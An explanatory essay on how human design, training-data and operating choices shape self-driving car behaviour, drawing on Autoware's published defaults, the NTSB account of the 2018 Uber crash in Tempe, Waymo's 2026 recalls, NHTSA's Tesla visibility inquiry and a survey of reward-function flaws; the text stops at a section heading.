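# How human choices in design, training data and operation shape what autonomous vehicles do

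## Where do people decide, in advance, how a self-driving car will drive?

In a self-driving car, hardware and software steer, brake, watch the road and respond to other traffic. Companies run such cars as taxis in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Many ordinary cars can also steer and brake for themselves while a driver supervises. A human driver decides most things on the spot, such as how much room to leave a cyclist or whether to wait for someone hovering at a kerb, but for an automated car people have decided much of this beforehand, sometimes years earlier. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, a paper on turning the British Highway Code into computer-readable rules, observe that no human makes decisions during the drive, so the general rules of behaviour have to be "determined at build time".

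An upstream choice is a decision that a person makes before a driving situation arises and that affects what the car does in that situation. Some upstream choices are easy to find because they are numbers in a settings file. Others, such as which recordings to train a driving network on, do not appear in any line of code.

### Who is driving

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), which are defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. A Level 2 system controls both steering and speed, but the human driver must "remain fully engaged in the driving task at all times", according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. From Level 3 upwards, the car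 has an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving while it is switched on. At Level 3, a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, no one has to be ready as long as the car stays within what the standards call its operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and hours in which its makers designed it to drive). A Level 5 system would have no such limits.

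The automation level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one Tesla can need a driver who watches the road while another on the same street does not. Tesla's customers can buy Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes as able to handle a whole city trip while the driver monitors it and stands ready to take control instantly. Its industry nickname is "L2++", but it is still driver assistance because the driver remains responsible. Tesla also runs a Robotaxi service. In August 2026, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the company's taxis in Austin appeared to be running fully autonomously.

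People also choose a car's operating limits in advance, and these limits strongly affect what it does. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, the Robotaxi service covered six US metropolitan areas in October 2026, mostly in small zones, on low-speed routes that largely avoided highways. Keeping a car off highways prevents it from making errors when merging onto them, regardless of how its software would have performed there.

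### One step off the kerb

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in the middle of a block, some way ahead of a car with an ADS. In the classical design, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, a chain of separate modules produces the car's response. Sensors collect raw data. Perception software finds and classifies the objects in it, prediction software estimates where they will go, and the planner chooses a path and speed. A controller then turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Companies seldom publish the settings inside these modules, but the developers of Autoware, an open-source driving system, do, so the human choices are unusually easy to see in its documentation. The published numbers are defaults that any user can change, and some come from older versions. They don't show which values a Waymo or a Tesla uses.

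The earliest choice is what the car can sense. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, combines cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. Waymo defends this combination in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), partly by arguing that radar works through heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Tesla relies on cameras alone. It argues that cameras plus enough driving data can match a richer set of sensors at a fraction of the cost, and Nebot and Berrio Perez put the hardware cost of a Waymo at roughly ten times that of a comparable Tesla. Both cars may detect a pedestrian equally well on a clear afternoon, but on a wet night the choice of sensors could matter more than any later decision.

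Next, the software has to classify the shape at the kerb. The detector in Autoware's *lidar_centerpoint* gives each candidate object a score and discards anything below 0.4. The score reflects the network's confidence, but the developers caution that it is not a probability, so passing the cut-off does not mean an object is at least 40 per cent likely to be real. Someone had to choose that cut-off, and a lower one would make the car react to more objects that aren't there, while a higher one would make it miss more people. The score also depends on the training data. The developers trained one version on about 28,000 lidar frames from the public nuScenes dataset and about 11,000 from the in-house collection of TIER IV, a company that works on Autoware. A pedestrian who looks unlike anyone in those frames, perhaps someone pushing a loaded handcart, is more likely to score low.

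Developers build assumptions about how people behave into prediction software. Autoware's *map_based_prediction* predicts that a person will move in a straight line at constant speed, except near a crosswalk. There, it adds a predicted path to the other side for anyone walking towards the crossing or standing near it, on the assumption that they intend to cross. So a person waiting at the kerb beside a painted crossing may have a predicted path into the road, but the same person waiting in the same posture mid-block does not.

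The planner then has to respond to the pedestrian. By default, Autoware's *Road User Stop* makes the car stop for pedestrians and bicycles within a 1-metre margin beside its planned path, and aims to leave 5 metres in front of them. It also limits planned braking to 2.5 metres per second squared, which is fairly gentle. Stopping distance is speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) the car needs about 39 metres to stop and must begin braking about 44 metres away to keep the 5-metre gap. At 30 km/h it must begin braking about 19 metres away. If the pedestrian steps out closer than that, the car cannot keep both the gap and the gentle braking, so someone must have decided in advance which takes priority.

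In the same list of defaults, the entry for "unknown" objects is switched off. If the detector finds a pedestrian but cannot classify them, this module will not stop the car, although another part of the software may. The developers acknowledge that the module "may fail to stop as expected" when the classification is wrong.

A different rule would have applied if the pedestrian had used a crosswalk. Autoware's *Crosswalk* compares how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the point where their paths meet. The car goes first if its time plus a safety margin is shorter than the pedestrian's. The documentation's example uses a margin of 4 seconds. If the car is 3 seconds away and the pedestrian is 6, the car stops, because 3 plus 4 is more than 6. With a margin of 2 seconds, the sum would be 5 and the car would drive on. Map-makers also make choices that affect how the car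 drives. In Autoware, they can tag a particular crossing to cap the car's speed there, whether or not anyone is nearby.

The important decisions have already been made by the time the controller acts. Engineers still tune how closely it follows the planned path and how abruptly it brakes, but passengers notice these settings more than pedestrians do.

### When nobody writes the choices down

The chain just described is a modular system. Many of the human choices in it are written down, which makes their influence easier to study. An end-to-end model replaces most of the chain with one trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, with few or no hand-written steps between. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla made this switch in 2024 with version 12 of its software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

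Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has explained why the company uses end-to-end AI instead of separate modules. Modules had been easier to debug, he said, but "codifying human values was really difficult", as quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports one example, deciding whether to drive around a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy calls such cases "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit, and argues that a network trained on human driving also learns human values.

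This means there may be no written rule that the car must leave a pedestrian at the kerb a 1-metre margin. The car instead learns how much room to leave during training, which Nebot and Berrio Perez divide into two phases. In the first, imitation learning, the network learns to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. In the second, it practises on rare and dangerous cases, many of them simulated, under a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. People choose the recordings, decide which drivers count as good, pick the rare cases and write the formula, but they do not set the clearance as a number. If the recorded drivers habitually passed close to people waiting at kerbs, a network that copied them would tend to do so too, and Nebot and Berrio Perez accept that imitation carries over "human-style biases". Elluswamy's view that this amounts to learning what humans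 value is hard to agree with, because people often drive in ways they would not defend afterwards.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) places Tesla and two younger companies, Wayve and Waabi, on the end-to-end side. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has an interest here because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends would favour a company with its long head start.

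Real designs are more alike than the rivalry between them suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training signals flow through the whole network, as in an end-to-end system. The model also produces explicit objects and road features that engineers can inspect, and a separate validation layer checks each path it proposes. The company's 2026 account adds that those checks include physical limits and traffic laws. Wayve's published diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system", which Understanding AI takes as a sign that its model is less of a single block than the marketing implies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the research, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and finds that current systems mostly keep some internal structure and train it around the final driving plan. It therefore makes sense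 to ask which of a given car's choices are written and which are learned. The answer matters in practice because hand-specified designs are often easier to understand and verify, while learned ones typically scale better, as *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) notes.

### Four groups of people

Engineers shape more of a self-driving car's behavior than anyone else. They select the sensors, divide the work between written rules and trained networks, set the thresholds and define what training rewards. They make most of these decisions before release, but each software update lets them change how every car in a fleet behaves.

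Annotators label or rate driving data. For example, they outline a pedestrian in an image or judge whether a recorded manoeuvre was good. Their judgements affect how a car drives once engineers train a network on them, and correcting a label later has no effect on the road until engineers retrain the network and deploy it. Software now does part of this job. Waymo uses automatic labellers to categorise driving data, which shifts some of the annotators' influence to the people who build and check that software.

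Once a car is built, its owner or fleet operator decides how to use it. The owner of a car with driver assistance chooses when to switch the system on and where to send it, and whoever is driving has to supervise. A fleet operator decides which streets to serve and at what hours, within the limits the engineers have set. It may also employ remote assistance staff, who give information or advice to a car that still does its own driving. One company can be both builder and operator, as Waymo is. Lambert reports that unsupervised driving in Tesla customers' cars, now due in the second quarter of 2027, would at first require owners to place their cars in Tesla's Robotaxi network, so Tesla would operate cars that its customers own.

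Regulators seldom change the software themselves. They set permits and conditions beforehand, and use crash reports, investigations and recalls afterwards. NHTSA, for example, has a standing order that requires the companies it names to report crashes in which an ADS was in use. Rules like these can still affect how a company operates its cars. Every Tesla Robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area carries a safety driver, which Lambert says is because Tesla does not want to hand over the data that California requires for anything above Level 2.

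### How much a choice settles

These people's choices influence what a car does to different degrees. A choice determines an outcome if, with everything else in the situation held fixed, the outcome follows from that choice and a different choice would have led to a different outcome. For example, the choice of crosswalk margin determines whether a car stops when it is 3 seconds away and the pedestrian is 6. They would arrive 3 seconds apart, so under the rule, the car stops if the margin is 4 seconds and goes if it is 2.

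Many choices affect how often something happens over thousands of similar encounters without determining what happens in any one of them. Examples include which frames to train on and whether to leave out lidar. A network trained on few images of people with handcarts will still detect some of the people with handcarts it encounters.

A person may also merely fail to prevent an outcome that has its source elsewhere. The clearest example is a driver who looks away while driver assistance steers towards someone in the road. A person can fail to prevent something only if they had a role in preventing it, and the levels of automation help determine who had that role. SAE International defines roles by the design of the system, not by what people actually do, so a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi did not brake either,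 but had no such role. Engineers who leave out an independent check on the planner, or a regulator who grants a permit without asking for one, may also have failed to prevent a crash, but it is harder to decide whether they had a duty to act than whether the driver did.

A single choice can affect some outcomes more strongly than others. The detection threshold of 0.4 removes an object scoring 0.39 from the list of detected objects for that instant. If the object is a pedestrian, the car won't necessarily hit them, because they may score 0.6 a tenth of a second later, when the car still has plenty of room to brake.

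## How does a design rule become a manoeuvre on the road?

A written rule affects a drive only when the software applies it to something the sensors have detected, and several rules usually apply at once. If the car then does something dangerous, its engineers may have written a rule that calls for a bad action in the situation they wrote it for. They may instead have written no rule for the situation, or ranked sensible rules badly, so that a less important one overrode a more important one. The fix depends on which of these happened, because engineers have to write a missing rule from scratch but can keep a badly ranked one and change its rank.

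### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own ADS hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning fault, recorded almost every step of the software's response in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber rewrote much of the software within the year, so the details don't describe today's robotaxis.

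The ADS was still under test. It did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped, while an employee in the driver's seat watched it and was supposed to step in if it failed. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. Its sensors worked and reported no faults. Radar picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software kept track of something at her position until the car hit her.

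The software's response to those detections depended on its prediction rules. It put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already found it. For example, if the software classified something in a traffic lane as a vehicle, it normally assigned it the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as standing still, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's way. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path.

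The log shows how these rules played out.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all those below) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
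| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

When a person walks steadily across a road, her past positions make her next one easy to predict. Uber's software discarded those positions each time it changed her class. When a class lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software assumed she had the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, which shifted her predicted path along the lane and away from her actual movement. At 1.5 seconds, the software detected that she was partly in the car's lane. It treated her as stationary, so it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

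The rule to discard an object's movement history when its label changed was wrong, because past movement is just as informative after the change. Labels change frequently in systems like this, so the rule applied often.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. In the NTSB's earlier, factual *Vehicle Automation Report*, investigators connected this to the lack of a crosswalk and wrote that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report is slightly less critical of Uber. It explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, but might still predict that they would cross if it could observe their speed and kept classifying them as pedestrians. Either way, the rules were incomplete, and the gap was foreseeable. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and the central reservation beside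 the crash site had decorative brickwork that looked like a footpath. The woman was breaking Arizona law by crossing there, but the four signs telling people not to cross were themselves evidence that someone expected people to try.

### The last 1.2 seconds

With 1.2 seconds left, the software predicted that the "bicycle" would be in the car's lane and that steering around it would no longer work. This counted as an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (engineers call this rate of build-up jerk). Uber had designed the software to hold back its braking for one second in an emergency, which it called action suppression. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and look for another path, or to let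 the operator take over. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the pause, the software calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe, the software found that it could not prevent the collision within the limits, so it sounded the alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

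The speeds in the log give a rough estimate of how much each rule mattered. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and moving at 43 mph. Tempe police determined that it could brake there at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 metres per second squared), which would stop it in about 21 metres once the brakes were fully on. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a lower speed, around 20 mph if the delay was 0.3 seconds. Under Uber's limits the car needed nearly 40 metres to stop, mainly because the braking took 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. If Uber had dropped the pause but kept those limits, and the car had immediately braked as hard as they allowed, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

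The one-second pause therefore made less difference than it first appears to. The cap on how fast braking could build up made more difference, and the prediction rules mattered most. The car was 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and even with Uber's gentle braking it could have stopped in about 42 metres. It didn't brake because the software predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane.

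Uber told investigators that it had introduced the pause because it worried that the software would detect a danger that did not exist and make the car perform an extreme manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. But Uber put avoiding such false alarms ahead of braking for a hazard that the software had already identified, and its choice not to have the car brake hard when a collision was unavoidable is difficult to defend however the two are ranked. The NTSB found that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

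Uber's priorities make more sense if the operator was expected to be watching, because the operator was the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Prosecutors later brought a criminal case against her. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing causes. The people who wrote the emergency rules were relying on a safeguard that others at Uber had weakened, by earlier cutting the number of operators per car from two to one and by rarely checking the recordings from the cameras pointed at operators.

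The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but both switched off whenever Uber's ADS was on. Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to decide which system to obey if both ordered it to brake. In the second case, the design lacked a ranking between two rules, and Uber dealt with this by switching one system off. After the crash, Uber addressed both problems by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on which system should have priority in which circumstances.

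When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, its software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object. It no longer paused in an emergency, it braked hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and its limit on how quickly braking could build up was four times higher. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is little evidence of how the new rules would have worked at 45 mph. Uber also replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. In the simulation, it recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran the simulation itself, and the newer version contained other changes, so the result does not show how much any one rule contributed.

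### Waymo and the closed lanes

A driverless Waymo has nobody on board ready to take over, so a fault in its priorities can affect how the car drives unless another part of the software catches it or someone intervenes remotely. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to the federal regulator, NHTSA. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo recalled the 3,871 cars in its fleet that could drive on freeways without a driver. It explained that they might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because the automated driving system was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because it failed to recognise the zone, or both.

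In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had put in place what it called operational mitigations, meant to improve the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones closing off lanes with active construction and entered those lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

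These may have been different faults. Waymo reported that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, and no ranking of priorities can help with a sign that the software has missed. For the Bay Area it offered both explanations. It did not name the "other freeway hazards", but suppose a car comes up behind something in its own lane that the software judges dangerous, and the only free space is behind a row of cones. If avoiding the object ranks above staying out of a closed lane, the planner will steer between the cones. Each rule is sound, and a human driver might do the same to avoid a certain crash. But people may be working on foot behind the cones, so the manoeuvre is a bad choice if the hazard is minor or the car could have braked instead. It is unclear whether anything like this happened in May, and Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

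Waymo addressed both possibilities with a software update that improved the recognition of construction zones and "more appropriately" ranked them over other freeway hazards. The update also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, a safeguard that works even after the other two measures have failed. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. It also changed its procedures for spotting planned roadworks and gave its remote assistance staff more scope to help a car that had entered them.

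Waymo told Reuters that it had "identified an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating after the first event on 11 April. By his count, this was the third time that a quick fix at Waymo had led to more incidents and then a recall. The earlier two cases involved cars entering flooded roads and cars passing stopped school buses.

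The flooding case is a clearer example of a car responding badly to something it had detected. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo stated that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. The software had detected the water, so it needed a rule requiring a stop more than it needed better recognition.

Waymo's cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. They led to a new recall, 26E086, which covered 4,488 cars with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway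 lanes", three days before the last three incidents.

The June remedy failed in the plain sense that cars were still driving into closed lanes. There were 13 entries in April and May and 11 in the autumn, but without the freeway miles driven in each period, no one can tell whether entries had become rarer per mile. It is also unclear whether the ranking was still at fault. Wilkins quotes a description of the autumn problem as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which he attributes to California's motor vehicle department, although his link leads to the recall notice. Whoever wrote it, the wording suggests a problem with recognising closed lanes rather than with weighing them against competing hazards. If so, Waymo may have fixed the order of its priorities in June while its cars still failed to recognise when those priorities applied.

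Waymo described the recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company says that the closed-lane events led to no collisions or injuries, and that its cars do better than comparable human drivers. Both claims could be true and the cars could still be bad at roadworks, since an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence of how they handle a rare situation. California had meanwhile barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then took them off freeways across the country. At the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy, and was relying on this operating limit to do what the software's rules could not do reliably.

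### Police who make up the rules as they go

Engineers can write down in advance what cones mean, but police officers often control traffic by suspending the normal rules on the spot, and a driver has to work out what they want. The day after the three cars entered the closed lanes, another Waymo came up behind a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes of a freeway to hold back traffic. The Waymo tried to overtake the patrol car and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused on first meeting a rolling roadblock but staying behind the patrol car out of common sense.

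This looks more like an incomplete set of rules than a wrong one. Passing a slow vehicle when there is room is normally fine, and moving around a vehicle with flashing lights can be right if it has stopped at an accident. Neither rule fits a police car that is driving slowly on purpose. A car without a rule for roadblocks falls back on whichever ordinary rule seems to match, which may be the wrong one.

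Waymo's second recall of November 2026 concerned how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand at junctions. It came after a collision in which, according to Waymo, the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers summarises the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

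The car seems to have applied the most obvious rule, that an officer's signal outranks the traffic light, but it probably lacked a good rule for how long a signal lasts. A human driver whom an officer has told to wait keeps waiting when a bus passes between them, because the order stands until the officer cancels it. If software treats the order as holding only while the officer is in view, the car goes back to following the ordinary rules of the junction when the bus blocks its view. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness. It discarded earlier information it needed about a pedestrian's movement because its latest reading was different.

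A longer memory would cause other problems. An officer may walk away without cancelling the last signal, and a car that waited for permission would block the junction, so engineers have to decide when an old instruction expires. Hogan raises the harder question of which instructions should take priority, such as when someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light, or when an officer directs it onto a highway where it is not allowed to drive. In the second case, the officer's instruction conflicts with the car's operating limits, and someone at the company has to decide beforehand which the car should follow.

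### Tesla's cameras

The choice of sensors comes before any of these rules, and it can create a need for new ones. In mid-2021 Tesla began to move from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Cameras work less well in glare, dust and fog, so Tesla also developed software meant to detect when they are not working well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA calls this a degradation detection system. Because Full Self-Driving is driver assistance, the warning is meant to help a driver who should already be watching the road.

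NHTSA opened an inquiry (PE24031) in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility in which Full Self-Driving had been in use. By the time it reported its findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it was counting nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the inquiry covered an estimated 2.4 million cars. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses with the same pattern of missing or late warnings, and in each of those the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the next and more thorough stage.

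NHTSA is investigating the system's failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver properly, which is a narrower problem than Tesla's removal of the radar. An alert that arrives just before a crash is close to useless, because the driver needs time to look, understand and brake. Tesla could make the system warn earlier, but it would then probably give more false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore warnings that are often false. Uber faced the same trade-off with its braking, except that a false alarm here distracts the driver instead of causing a violent stop.

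Leaving out radar could plausibly have raised the risk of these crashes, because radar works better than cameras in dust and fog, and a disagreement between the two sensors would have been a hint that one of them was failing. But the evidence against the choice of sensors is much weaker than the evidence against the warning system, because NHTSA's summary doesn't compare Teslas with and without radar, and radar has weaknesses of its own, such as trouble telling a stopped car from a metal sign.

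Tesla has responded by improving the software. It began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so a better version of the same rule would apparently not have changed the other six. In April 2025 Tesla also announced a "direct photon-counting" method of reading its cameras, which it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If it works as described, it would deal with low sun but may not deal with dust or fog. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated system or which cars had it.

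The total of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened while the system was in use, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

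## How do numerical weights trade safety against progress and comfort?

Ranking one rule above another settles a clear conflict between them, but most driving consists of smaller compromises. All driving carries some risk, and avoiding a collision sometimes requires uncomfortable braking. Engineers therefore often express safety, progress and comfort as numbers, multiply each by a weight and add the results. The weights determine how much safety the car gives up for a quicker or smoother trip.

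### One score for each path

A cost function is a formula that scores possible paths, so that the planner picks the one with the lowest score. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × delay) + (w₃ × discomfort)

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist, and its planner chooses between two paths by picking the one with the lower weighted total of risk, delay and discomfort. In this invented example, staying behind has a risk of 1, a delay of 8 and a discomfort of 1. Overtaking has a risk of 3, a delay of 1 and a discomfort of 2. If the weight on risk is 2 and the other weights are 1, the total is 2 + 8 + 1 = 11 for staying behind and 6 + 1 + 2 = 9 for overtaking, so the car overtakes. If an engineer raises the weight on risk to 4, the totals become 13 and 15, and the car stays behind. The two paths tie when the weight on risk is 3. Raising it from 4 to 40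 would not change this decision, though it would probably change many others.

A weight sets how much of one goal the planner will give up for another. If the planner measures delay in seconds, a risk weight of 3 means that the car will accept one more unit of risk if doing so saves more than three seconds. The number in the settings file sets this trade-off, even though few engineers would write it out in a specification.

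*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation to show how abruptly the chosen path can change. The simulation is based on a real case in which a Tesla using Full Self-Driving stayed behind a cyclist where road markings forbade overtaking. In the simulation, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each path gets a score from three points of view: a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants plenty of room and does not want a car following for long. The car takes the path with the highest weighted total, which is equivalent to a cost function with the signs reversed.

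With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap ranked first and staying behind the cyclist ranked last. Overtaking with the large gap ranked first when the cyclist's weight was high enough, and staying behind ranked first when the policymaker's weight was high enough. Near these thresholds, a small change in the weights switched the car from one path to another.

Equal weights favour the path that passes closest to the cyclist, which is odd because they sound fair. This may be partly because the researchers averaged each score over the whole path. A few seconds of passing too close lower the average only a little, while a car that stays behind keeps losing points for as long as it follows. If they had scored the most dangerous moment instead, a different path might have ranked first with the same weights. They also added a balance factor, which lowers the scores when the weights are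 uneven, to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. But it multiplies every path's score by the same number, so for any given set of weights it can't change which path ranks first.

Engineers can also put weights on how risk is shared between people. *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2023) describes a planner that combines several principles, including keeping the total risk low, treating people equally and giving priority to whoever is worst off. These principles can conflict. Suppose one path gives a cyclist a risk of 5 and the passenger a risk of 1, and another gives each of them a risk of 4. The first path has the lower total (6 against 8), but the second is better for the person who is worst off (4 against 5). If an engineer divides all the weight between those two principles, the planner takes the first path whenever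 total risk gets more than a third of the weight, and the cyclist then bears most of the risk.

Explicit weights let outsiders see the trade-off but don't justify it, and people disagree about who is entitled to set them. Kirchmair and Paulo criticised planners of this kind in 2023. Suryana and colleagues summarise the objection as being that it is unclear how the designers chose the ethical principles and how the planner resolves conflicts between them.

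### Points for good driving

In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the software's behaviour during training. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score. The finished car may not contain the reward function, but its driving still reflects the function's weights.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the reward functions in 19 research papers, including every paper on the subject that they had found at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten of the papers in depth, often writing to the authors for missing details, and applied eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five checks reveals a flaw in the reward function, while failing one of the last three is only a warning.

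| Check | What would be wrong | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for behaviour that designers expect to help, with no safeguard against side effects | At least 13 of 19 rewarded such behaviour. None of the 8 studied in depth discussed a safeguard |
| Order of preference | A worse drive scores higher than a better one | 7 of 9 scored a trip ending in a crash above staying parked |
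| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than parking even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager has |
| Loopholes | The trained car earns points by behaving badly | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters earns or loses no points | All 10 |
| Redundant attributes | The formula counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
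| Trial and error | Designers adjust the formula until the trained car looks good | All 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the set-up | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping gives a car points or penalties for its behaviour along the way, because a car that earns points only on arrival gets little guidance before then. Shaping rules that look sensible can be wrong in particular situations. One paper's reward formula penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In a milder case, cars in a racing game failed to take the fastest line because the formula rewarded them for staying in the middle of the track.

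The second check compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never sets off. The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, failed this check. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress. According to Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, it deducted 0.00002 points for total damage to the car and 2 for leaving the lane. A one-kilometre trip that ended in a wreck at the halfway point would score 501, against 0 for staying parked. Completing the trip would score 1,003, so the formula did favour arriving intact, but anyone using it to decide whether the car was fit to drive at all would have got the wrong answer.

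### One crash every P kilometres

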